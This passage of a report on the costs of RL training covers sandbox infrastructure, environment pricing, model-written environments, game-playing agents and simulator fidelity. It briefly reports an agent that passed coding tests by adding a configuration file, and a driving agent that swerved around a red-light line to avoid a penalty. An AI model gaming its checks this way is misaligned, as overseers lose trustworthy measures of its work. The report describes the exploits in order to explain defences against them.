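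Sandboxes also spend much of their time waiting for the model. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. In a sample of these, the sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. They can't simply be shut down while they wait, because the agent's files and running programs must still be there when it acts again.

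DeepSeek uses the idle time by packing sandboxes tightly. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one machine can hold up to 3,200 containers (lightweight sandboxes that share the machine's operating system), and that about 160 machines serve about 3 million sandboxes a day. Memory then becomes a bottleneck, because an idle sandbox uses little processing power but still occupies memory. Amazon instead reserves two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox. One type of machine in its cluster has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21.

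Starting a sandbox can take longer than using it, especially when many runs request sandboxes at once. Two Amazon runs that started together requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second. In a test with 10,000 requests, half the sandboxes were ready after 116 seconds and the last after 308. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and setting up environments took 78% of the time the agents spent on their attempts.

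Stronger isolation for security adds to the delay. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that set-up and the agent's actions take up most of the time in containers, and that more strongly isolated sandboxes take longer to start. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with a simpler form of isolation that is much faster to prepare.

Developers can keep the GPUs busier by updating the model on finished attempts while others are still running, although a stalled attempt still takes up a place that another could have used. Simulated people can also cause delays. In *AutoForge* (2025), agents practise with software tools while a language model plays the customer. Running the agents' tool calls took almost no time, and most of the delay in the environment's feedback came from waiting for the simulated customer to reply.

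### What people charge for environments and tasks

The labour in term B has grown into an industry. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. They distinguish the environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, from the tasks that an agent does in it. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result.

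| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000, rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 |

Interviewees recalled these prices from memory, except for the website figure, which comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such sites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates websites, and can reuse them for later models. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

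The price of an environment matters less when it is spread over many tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 500 tasks adds $600 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100. A coding environment often contains just one task, but it is relatively cheap to set up from an existing program and its tests.

Even at these prices, the leading companies still spend more on computation than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in a year, and compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about 19 billion dollars on computation for research and development in 2026. The figures come from different companies and neither records actual spending, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold even if they were considerably wrong.

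Some companies that sell tasks argue that the price per task should rise. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that the computation for one task costs $480 per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. They conclude that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a poor task wastes all that computation. If each attempt only passes or fails, the $480 buys at most 64 bits of information, at a cost of at least $7.50 per bit.

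Two of the assumptions raise the estimate. The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues put the average at the time at 100,000, which would reduce the cost per run to $96. The $15 was the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues defend it as the income a company gives up by using its capacity for training instead of selling it, but a company with spare capacity gives up less. Their firm, Mechanize, also makes its money building such tasks. Their argument shows that quality is worth paying for, but not that good tasks must be expensive to make.

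In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) base their case for expensive tasks on the expertise needed to make them. They argue that low-paid contractors could label images but can't design a realistic test of an infrastructure engineer's work. Such a test has to reward systems that survive failures and attacks, not just code that runs once. They expect designing one to take full-time specialists months. Barber and Denain's interviewees agree that domain knowledge matters, but one founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

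Much of that checking is meant to stop agents from earning rewards without doing the task. Amazon's team found that an earlier agent had bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file, so the service now removes such files before grading. For two tasks in a widely used set of software problems, the tests passed even if the agent changed nothing. The team also ran the set's 500 reference solutions under different conditions, such as with and without internet access, and 15 passed under some conditions but failed under others. An agent trained on wrong rewards like these learns something false, and more computation doesn't correct the error.

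Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and developers have to keep paying for new ones.

### Environments written by models

Language models can now write environments for a tiny fraction of what people charge. *EnvScaler* (2026) has models choose a topic, program a set of software tools and test them over up to 100 rounds, which costs about $1 per environment plus $0.06 per scenario. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) spent $302 in total to produce 1,118 practice environments that imitate real applications. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports higher costs, averaging $4.10 per environment and reaching $11.80 for software engineering, though it treats the ratios between these amounts as more meaningful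 than the amounts themselves.

Models can also turn one environment into many tasks. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods for coding. Scale-SWE divides the work among three agents, which build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. SWE-smith uses one copy of a program for thousands of tasks. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break a working system, and the records of the damage become tasks for other agents.

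Many generated environments fail basic checks. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.9%, with about three minutes of computation per environment. In *GUI-GENESIS*, 82.65% passed the system's own verification, but the final versions of the rest were kept to match a comparison with real applications. *ReSyn* (2026) filtered more strictly. It generated about 800 small reasoning environments and kept 418 after a language model judged their quality and further tests removed those of unsuitable difficulty. The three rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even at ReSyn's yield of about one in two, discarding failures would only double the cost of each environment kept, for example from one dollar to two.

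Errors that automatic checks miss are the more serious problem. When one model writes both an environment and its grader, the same misunderstanding can enter both, and every check then passes. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to produce buggy website copies that are useless for training. A dollar environment is also a different product from a $300,000 copy of Slack. It may be a small database with a few tools, while the Slack copy is meant to reproduce the behaviour of a large commercial program.

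*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* ranks adding environments above the other ways to spend a training budget. By its calculation, this ranking holds only while an environment costs less than about $40, which is 3.4 times the highest cost it measured. The ranking therefore applies to generated environments but not to $20,000 websites, where adding tasks to each site may be a better use of the money.

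Like other synthetic data, generated environments pass on human data indirectly, because the models that write them were trained on it. *GUI-GENESIS* also starts from recorded use of real applications.

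## Go, StarCraft and Minecraft learned with and without human data

The compute used per step or task doesn't show which kind of training takes less compute overall, because an agent that starts from human data may need far fewer steps. The best evidence comes from games that some agents have learned with human data and others without. In Go, both players see the whole board. In StarCraft II, players can't see much of the map, and the game requires thousands of quick decisions. Minecraft is an open world with no winner, so researchers often ask agents to obtain a diamond, which takes a lot of preparation.

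### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory. One of the networks in DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by RL. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate which player would win. AlphaGo chose each move with a search that used both networks. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

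AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced the following year, skipped the thousands of human games that earlier versions had learned from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that starts with random moves and uses a single network to suggest moves and estimate the winner. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At every earlier position in the line, the simulation picks the move a with the highest value of

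Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gives to that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore first tries moves to which the network gives a high probability, but soon turns to others unless those moves lead to good positions. It usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. AlphaZero later extended this method to chess and shogi.

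AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Investors in Ineffable Intelligence cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence that agents do better without human data, but the two programs also had different networks and training methods.

Silver and colleagues measured part of that difference by training four network designs on the same self-play games. Using a residual network, which makes very deep networks easier to train, raised the program's Elo rating by more than 600 points. Combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. The ratings of four versions of AlphaGo also suggest that the new method mattered more than removing human games.

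| Program | Started from human games? | Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Old | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Old | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | New | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | New | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the new network design and training algorithm but started from human games. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which is about three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's lead over Lee. AlphaGo Zero still beat Master by 89 games to 11. This gap can't be attributed to the human games alone, because Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and quick simulated games to help evaluate positions.

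For a more direct comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves instead of the search's choices. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set. The human-trained player was stronger at first, and its network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training. Imitation alone therefore produced a weaker player, but the experiment doesn't show whether self-play would have gone worse if it had started from the human-trained network.

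The comparison also gave self-play much more computation. Silver and colleagues write that it needed only a few more hours than learning from human games, but that compares time, not computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require about 1.6 trillion network evaluations. The network learned from about 1.4 billion positions in that time, and learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it. Playing the games therefore took more than 300 times as much computation as learning from them, and a network that learns from existing human games doesn't need to play any.

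### Why Go suits self-play

A computer can simulate Go with very little computation, and the simulation is exact, so there is no gap between the game a program trains on and the game it plays. AlphaGo Zero can calculate the exact position after any sequence of moves, and its search depends on this. Without search, its network had an Elo rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program.

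Go also gives a useful reward from the first game. Even two programs that play at random finish with a winner, and self-play keeps opponents evenly matched, so each result provides nearly one bit of information. A player never has more than 362 choices, one for each point on the board plus a pass. The rules are the same on a rotated or reflected board, so each position can be used in eight versions.

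AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. But it learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later than human beginners do. A short human lesson could have taught it the idea early.

Later programs needed much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a 50-fold reduction compared with similar methods. ELF OpenGo, which replicated AlphaZero's approach, had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, also without human games. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), that run took 513 GPU days, and training KataGo's later, stronger networks took over 15,000.

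KataGo saves computation partly by getting more information out of each game. Its network learns to predict which player will own each point on the board as well as who will win. The ownership of 361 points can give many more bits than the winner, although neighbouring points usually belong to the same player. Wu says much of the speedup might carry over to other problems and the rest depends on knowledge of Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is more cautious about how well the methods transfer. KataGo also saves computation by searching some moves only briefly, which lets it finish more of Go's long games, but a chess program may gain more from searching more positions carefully.

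Self-play can also leave weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't expose, because a program and its copy share the same blind spots and may not learn to exploit them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained opponents to attack KataGo that beat it even though it is superhuman in normal play.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, usually for about ten minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar chooses from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it can't calculate the exact consequences of its actions, because it can't see most of what its opponent is doing. It therefore acts without searching ahead.

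In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 wins by the very best players. After this imitation stage, the agent ranked above 84% of human players. DeepMind (2019) reports that a preliminary version beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games before any reinforcement learning.

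RL then raised AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players, and it reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three playable races. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 TPUs (Google's AI chips) per agent. Each agent had 16,000 games running at once on about 4,200 processor cores.

The human games were a small fraction of the total experience. At about ten minutes each, they add up to roughly 18 years of play. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, using each one twice, so it collected nearly 100 billion new steps in 44 days. With an average of 0.37 seconds between decisions, that is more than a thousand years of play.

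That small fraction made a large difference. Vinyals and colleagues varied how AlphaStar used human data in a smaller experiment with one map and one race.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

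On this scale, a program that never acts is rated zero and the game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418, so the agent trained without human data was weaker than the easiest opponent in the comparison. A 400-point advantage corresponds to winning about 84% of games.

Starting RL from the imitating agent added only 84 points to imitation alone. Penalising the agent throughout training when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating agent added another 380. Giving AlphaStar an extra reward in some games for following an order of construction or a mix of units from a recorded human game added 140 more. Human data was therefore more useful as a continuing guide to what to try than as a starting point.

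Vinyals and colleagues explain this with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them, it wastes resources and loses more games, so RL makes it build them less often. To discover that aircraft can win, the agent would have to make a long series of correct choices by chance. If this took ten choices, each with a probability of 1%, the agent would make them all about once in 10²⁰ attempts, whereas a recording of a human game shows it the whole series.

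Self-play produces a winner in nearly every AlphaStar game, as it does in Go, but the reward provides little information about strategies that neither side has tried. Self-play can also cycle, with strategy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. AlphaStar's agents therefore played against a league of earlier versions and specialised opponents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. In another small experiment, pure self-play reached almost the same rating as a mixture that included older opponents, but its lowest win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

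These experiments don't prove that StarCraft can't be learned without human data. They stopped after 10 billion steps, about a tenth of the steps each agent got in the full training run, and the agent without human data got no reward until the game ended. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at Dota 2, a similarly complex game, though with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters. It learned from rewards that people had designed by hand, which are another way for people to guide what an agent tries.

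AlphaStar also shows how human data can restrict an agent. Its interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to use this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its training on human play. The restriction suited them because they wanted a fair match, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wanted the strongest possible player.

### The Minecraft diamond task

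To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, turn it into planks and sticks, and make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a better pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player then smelts the ore in a furnace, makes an iron pickaxe and looks for a diamond underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

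OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* started from recordings of people playing Minecraft. Most online videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a model to infer them, using about 2,500 hours of video in which paid players had also recorded their actions. Inferring the keys is easier than learning to play. When an inventory screen opens, for example, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. The model then labelled about 270,000 hours of web video with its best guesses, and an agent learned to imitate them. After 194,000 hours of RL in the game, the agent could make diamond tools. Baker and colleagues said that tasks like this were impossible to learn by RL from scratch.

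DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), obtained diamonds from scratch the following year. The agent learned a world model from its own play and practised inside it in sequences of 16 steps. Every trained copy found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Training took nine days on one GPU, while Hafner and colleagues say VPT's took nine days on 720 GPUs.

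DreamerV3's performance on 14 other tasks depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. An agent without human data can therefore use its observations to make up for much of the information that rewards lack.

*Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4's knowledge to explore Minecraft and build a library of skills, without changing the model's parameters. Hafner and colleagues say that it obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. However, it gave high-level commands to MineFlayer, a program that people had written to control a Minecraft character, instead of using a mouse and keyboard.

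In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4's world model, a learned simulator of Minecraft, on 2,541 hours of the recordings made by VPT's paid players. The agent learned to imitate the players and then practised by RL inside the world model, without training in the game itself. It obtained a diamond in seven of 1,000 hour-long test games (0.7%). With so few successes, the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recorded data.

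| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Voyager | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 2,500 hours of play with recorded actions and 270,000 hours of web video | None | The text that GPT-4 learned from | 2,541 hours of play with recorded actions |
| Training in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | Explores, but its parameters don't change | None |
| Hardware reported for training | 720 GPUs for 9 days | 1 GPU for 9 days | None, because GPT-4 was already trained | 256 to 1,024 TPUs |
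| What it sees | Small images | Very small images and a list of its items | Information from MineFlayer | Larger images |
| How it acts | Mouse and keyboard | Movement keys and single commands for crafting | High-level commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Result | Diamond tools | Every trained copy found a diamond | Items about as advanced as DreamerV3's | A diamond in 0.7% of games |

### Why the Minecraft results are hard to compare

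DreamerV3 used RL to learn the task from scratch, but it played an easier version than VPT did, so we don't know whether it could learn VPT's version. VPT has to open a crafting screen and drag items into the right squares, while DreamerV3 can craft an item with a single command. DreamerV3's version also changes how blocks break, so that the agent doesn't have to hold a key down for long. If breaking a block took three seconds, or 60 steps, an agent that pressed the right key with a probability of 90% at each step would hold it for all 60 steps only about 0.2% of the time.

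The results also measure success differently, over a whole training run for DreamerV3 and per game for Dreamer 4. Each copy of DreamerV3 found at least one diamond during training, but it played at least 2,700 games. An agent that succeeded in only 0.7% of its games would almost certainly find a diamond in that many. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 could therefore be similarly skilled in a single game.

The Dreamer 4 paper compares several agents more fairly by testing them on the same version of the game. The table shows how often each agent obtained three of the items.

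| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, without RL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4, with RL in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Starting from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on a large amount of general text and images, helped a great deal. Starting from a world model trained only on Minecraft helped more, even though Gemma 3 had used far more data and computation. A small amount of relevant human data can therefore help more than a large amount of general data. Practice in the world model through RL also reduced the average time Dreamer 4 took to make an iron pickaxe, when it succeeded, from 17 minutes to 13.

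VPT's low score needs some qualification, because every other agent in the table received an ordered list of subgoals, such as collecting logs, making planks and mining iron ore. Without the list, the agent trained from scratch to imitate players made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of games instead of 53.8%. That is still better than VPT, which had 100 times more video. For the agent that started from the world model, removing the list cut the success rate for an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 0.1%. The list makes the task easier because agents no longer have to work out what to do next.

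Labelling also affects the comparison, because VPT learned from guesses about which keys players had pressed, while the other agents learned from recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues found that a world model can learn with recorded actions for only a small fraction of its video. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. This produced 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and all of it by another. Video without recorded actions could therefore supply most of what a world model needs to learn.

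### Counting the cost of pretraining

Voyager needed no training of its own, but it relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained using an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DreamerV3's GPU can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so its nine days of training used at most about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-4's pretraining used at least 80,000 times as much.

It would be unfair to charge all of this to Voyager, because people use GPT-4 for many other things. If k skills share the pretraining equally, the cost of each is roughly

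C_pre / k + C_skill

where C_pre is the computation for pretraining and C_skill is the additional computation for one skill. If learning each skill from scratch took as much computation as DreamerV3 used, pretraining would have to replace about 80,000 such training runs before it paid for itself. That is plausible for a model with millions of users, but not for one that only plays Minecraft. Comparing C_skill alone is reasonable for a developer who already has a pretrained model. It is misleading for someone deciding whether pretraining is worthwhile in the first place.

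The formula also assumes that pretraining helps with every skill. Gemma 3's pretraining helped less than a world model trained on Minecraft, so a developer interested only in Minecraft would have done better to collect recordings of the game.

Training from scratch also takes work that the reported training times leave out. AlphaGo Zero's developers chose its search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then chose the settings for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. This is less of a problem for DreamerV3, which used the same settings in Minecraft as in more than 150 other tasks, though researchers had to develop those settings first.

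Paying people to produce data may cost less than the computation. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 2,500 hours of play by VPT's paid players would cost $50,000. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, running 720 GPUs for nine days would cost about $311,000. Paying people to record the 270,000 hours of web video would have cost $5.4 million at the same wage, but the video already existed. Such recordings are less likely to exist for a new machine or a private workplace than for a popular game.

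### When human data saves cost and when it limits an agent

Human data helps most when an agent would almost never succeed by chance. In Go, random play produces wins to learn from. In StarCraft, random play may produce wins too, but it won't produce the long sequences of actions that a good strategy needs. In Minecraft, the chance of success depends heavily on the interface. Single commands for crafting shorten the sequence an agent has to discover, and for DreamerV3 they seem to have partly replaced the kind of human recordings that VPT learned from. People can therefore help an agent explore by demonstrating the task, designing intermediate rewards or simplifying the actions.

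An exact simulator also makes human data less necessary, because an agent can search ahead instead of relying on examples. AlphaGo Zero had such a simulator, but AlphaStar didn't. DreamerV3 had to learn a world model, but it could correct the model's mistakes by playing more. Dreamer 4 couldn't do this because it trained only on recordings. Its world model had only 9.6 seconds of memory and sometimes changed the items in the player's inventory.

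Training only by imitation limited agents in all three games. Such agents lost to self-play agents in Go, ranked far below the final AlphaStar in StarCraft, and never obtained a diamond in Dreamer 4's Minecraft tests. There is much weaker evidence that human data still limits an agent after RL. The main evidence is that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, though their inputs also differed, and that AlphaStar didn't use the full freedom of its interface. But in AlphaStar's experiments, the agents that stayed closer to human play were stronger.

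This difference between Go and StarCraft may be partly due to the amount of computation used in training. A penalty for departing from human play stops an agent from wasting time on hopeless actions, but it also discourages good actions that people never take. On balance, the penalty probably helps when computation is limited, but it might hurt when the budget is very large. To test this, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical agents, one from human data and one from scratch, until neither improved any further. AlphaStar's experiment without human data comes closest, but it ended far too early to show where that agent would have stopped improving.

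## How faithful a simulator must be

AlphaGo Zero played its matches under the same rules it had trained under, so it couldn't learn anything false from its simulator. A robot, a self-driving car or a customer-service agent acts in a world that its simulator only approximates. How close the approximation must be depends on the skill, and a simulator can be accurate in some respects but not in others.

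### Kinds of fidelity

| Kind of fidelity | What has to match the world | What can go wrong in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | How things move | The agent takes bends at speeds that would make a real car skid |
| Appearance | What the sensors pick up | The agent doesn't recognise a cyclist at dusk |
| Behaviour of others | How people and other agents act | The agent expects drivers to give way when they won't |
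| Reward | What counts as success | The agent runs red lights because nothing penalises it |
| Breadth | The range of situations | The agent meets its first roundabout on a real road |

High fidelity of one kind doesn't make up for low fidelity of another. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving agents by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the agents. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and an agent loses reward if it crosses the line on red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. This error was in the reward, so an accurate map couldn't prevent one agent from learning to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

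Sisask and colleagues then tested this agent in CARLA, a separate driving simulator, and inspected 110 of its red-light violations. About 16% involved the oncoming lane. They attribute the other 84% to a second mismatch in the reward. CARLA penalises a car that has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red, but the training simulator did not.

Errors in a simulator's physics can also create shortcuts. The team's early agents took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the tyres' grip.

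The damage from an error also depends on how long the agent acts. Suppose that at each step, the simulator and the world lead to different results with a probability of at most ε. Over H steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

The transfer gap, measured as a difference in success rates, can't be larger than this. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is about 10% for a 100-step task and 63% for a 1,000-step task. The actual gap is usually much smaller, because an agent can see the result of each action and correct for it. A driver whose car turns less than expected turns the wheel further. The agent doesn't correct errors in the reward this way, because it sees nothing wrong when it drives around a red light.

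### Closing the gap for physical robots

Engineers have three main ways to narrow the transfer gap for robots, and they often combine them.

System identification means measuring the real machine. Engineers send a series of commands to a robot's knee motor, record how the knee moves, and run the same commands in the simulator. If the simulated knee bends 30 degrees and the real one 27, they adjust settings such as friction and motor strength. In symbols, they look for the settings ξ that minimise

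Σ (x_real − x_sim(ξ))²

where x is the position of the knee and the sum runs over all the measurements. This works well for quantities that stay the same, but a joint can wear out and a floor can get wet.

Domain randomisation means training the agent in many versions of the simulator, each with different settings, to maximise its average reward across all of them. If the range of settings is wide enough, the real machine behaves like one more version. Sisask and colleagues varied tyre grip and multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden number between 0.9 and 1.1. Agents trained without these multipliers steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. But too wide a range can make the agent perform worse. An agent that has to walk on both ice and carpet may shuffle on both, unless it can work out which one it is standing on.

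Fine-tuning on real data can take two forms. The agent can continue training on the real machine, which is slow and breaks things. Or engineers can record some real runs, train a model to predict the simulator's errors, and use its predictions to correct the simulator. The agent then continues training in the corrected simulator.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) relied mainly on domain randomisation. The training program widened the range of settings, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, whenever the agent was doing well. The agent practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Its network had a memory, so it could infer a cube's properties from how the cube moved. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the solution took 15 rotations, but only 20% of the time when it took 26. Small errors add up over long tasks. A hand that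 completes 97% of its rotations will complete 15 in a row only about 63% of the time. A conventional algorithm worked out which rotations to make, so the agent learned only how to carry them out.

Four years later, a racing drone called Swift beat three human champions in 15 of 25 races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained it in a simulator, then flew it on the real track. They measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added models of these errors to the simulator for further training. This took only a small amount of real flight. The simulator had to be accurate in a few respects, such as aerodynamics and sensor noise, but it had to cover only one known track. Swift hadn't learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

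*ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to humanoid robots. A robot first learns in simulation to imitate movements from human data, then performs them in the real world. The researchers record these performances and use them to train a model that adjusts the robot's actions in the simulator so that the simulated motion matches the recordings. The robot then practises again in simulation with that model in place.

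Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, partly because objects vary in shape, weight and softness. Researchers therefore often mix simulated and real examples. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1 model on robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. In 2025 the company reported that it generated 780,000 synthetic examples in 11 hours, and that adding them to the real data improved performance by 40%. These results show that imperfect simulation is a useful supplement to real demonstrations, but not that it can replace them.

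### Driving with simulated drivers

A car also needs to predict other drivers, whose behaviour no known equation describes. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, avoided this problem by having one network control every road user. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on one map. Each agent gains reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking, among other things. The weights of these terms differ between agents, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No agent can see the others' weights or destinations, so each has to cope with behaviour it can't reliably predict.

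Gigaflow is crude in other respects. Vehicles are rectangles and roads are sets of points, and the agent receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them in camera images. This makes the simulator very fast. The agent drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. The reported cost was less than $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

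Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the agent on three public benchmarks without further training and reported the best results so far on all three. The table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan, whose scenarios come from recordings of real traffic.

| System | How it chooses what to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | A network trained on human driving | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | A formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 77 |
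| PDM-Hybrid | Mostly hand-written rules, with a learned component | 92.1 |
| Diffusion-ES | A model of human driving combined with a search | 92.2 |
| Gigaflow | A network trained by self-play | 93.8 |

Gigaflow's agent slightly outperformed the best earlier systems without using human driving data. On CARLA's standard test routes, it scored 93, compared with 90 for a hand-designed driver. In Waymax, a benchmark based on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team reviewed every collision and judged that the agent could have avoided five.

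These tests contain less human behaviour than they seem to. In nuPlan, the other cars start where real cars were, but then follow the centre of their lane at speeds set by the IDM formula. In Waymax, they follow the paths that people drove, but the formula again sets their speed. The scores show that the agent can drive among simple, reactive cars on real roads, but they are much weaker evidence that it can drive among people. Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, which made CARLA a less independent test than the other two.

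The figure for safety is even harder to interpret. When Gigaflow's agent controlled every car, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all the simulated drivers had the same habits, and none had to recognise a pedestrian in the rain. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not yet evidence about real cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moves closer to real driving by training agents from rendered images.

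The Tartu team tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach, but their agents scored only 17 to 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's scored 92 to 99. Their two agents had 57 and 630 years of practice instead of 9,500, used networks about a tenth of the size, and never trained on CARLA's maps, so this isn't strictly a failed replication. Even the agent with only 57 years of practice collided with cars and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and taking wrong turns. An agent can learn to avoid collisions with little more than moving rectangles and a penalty, but to learn to obey stop signs it needs a reward that takes them into account. The Tartu agents stopped at stop signs mainly when another vehicle was coming.

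### Learning which conventions people follow

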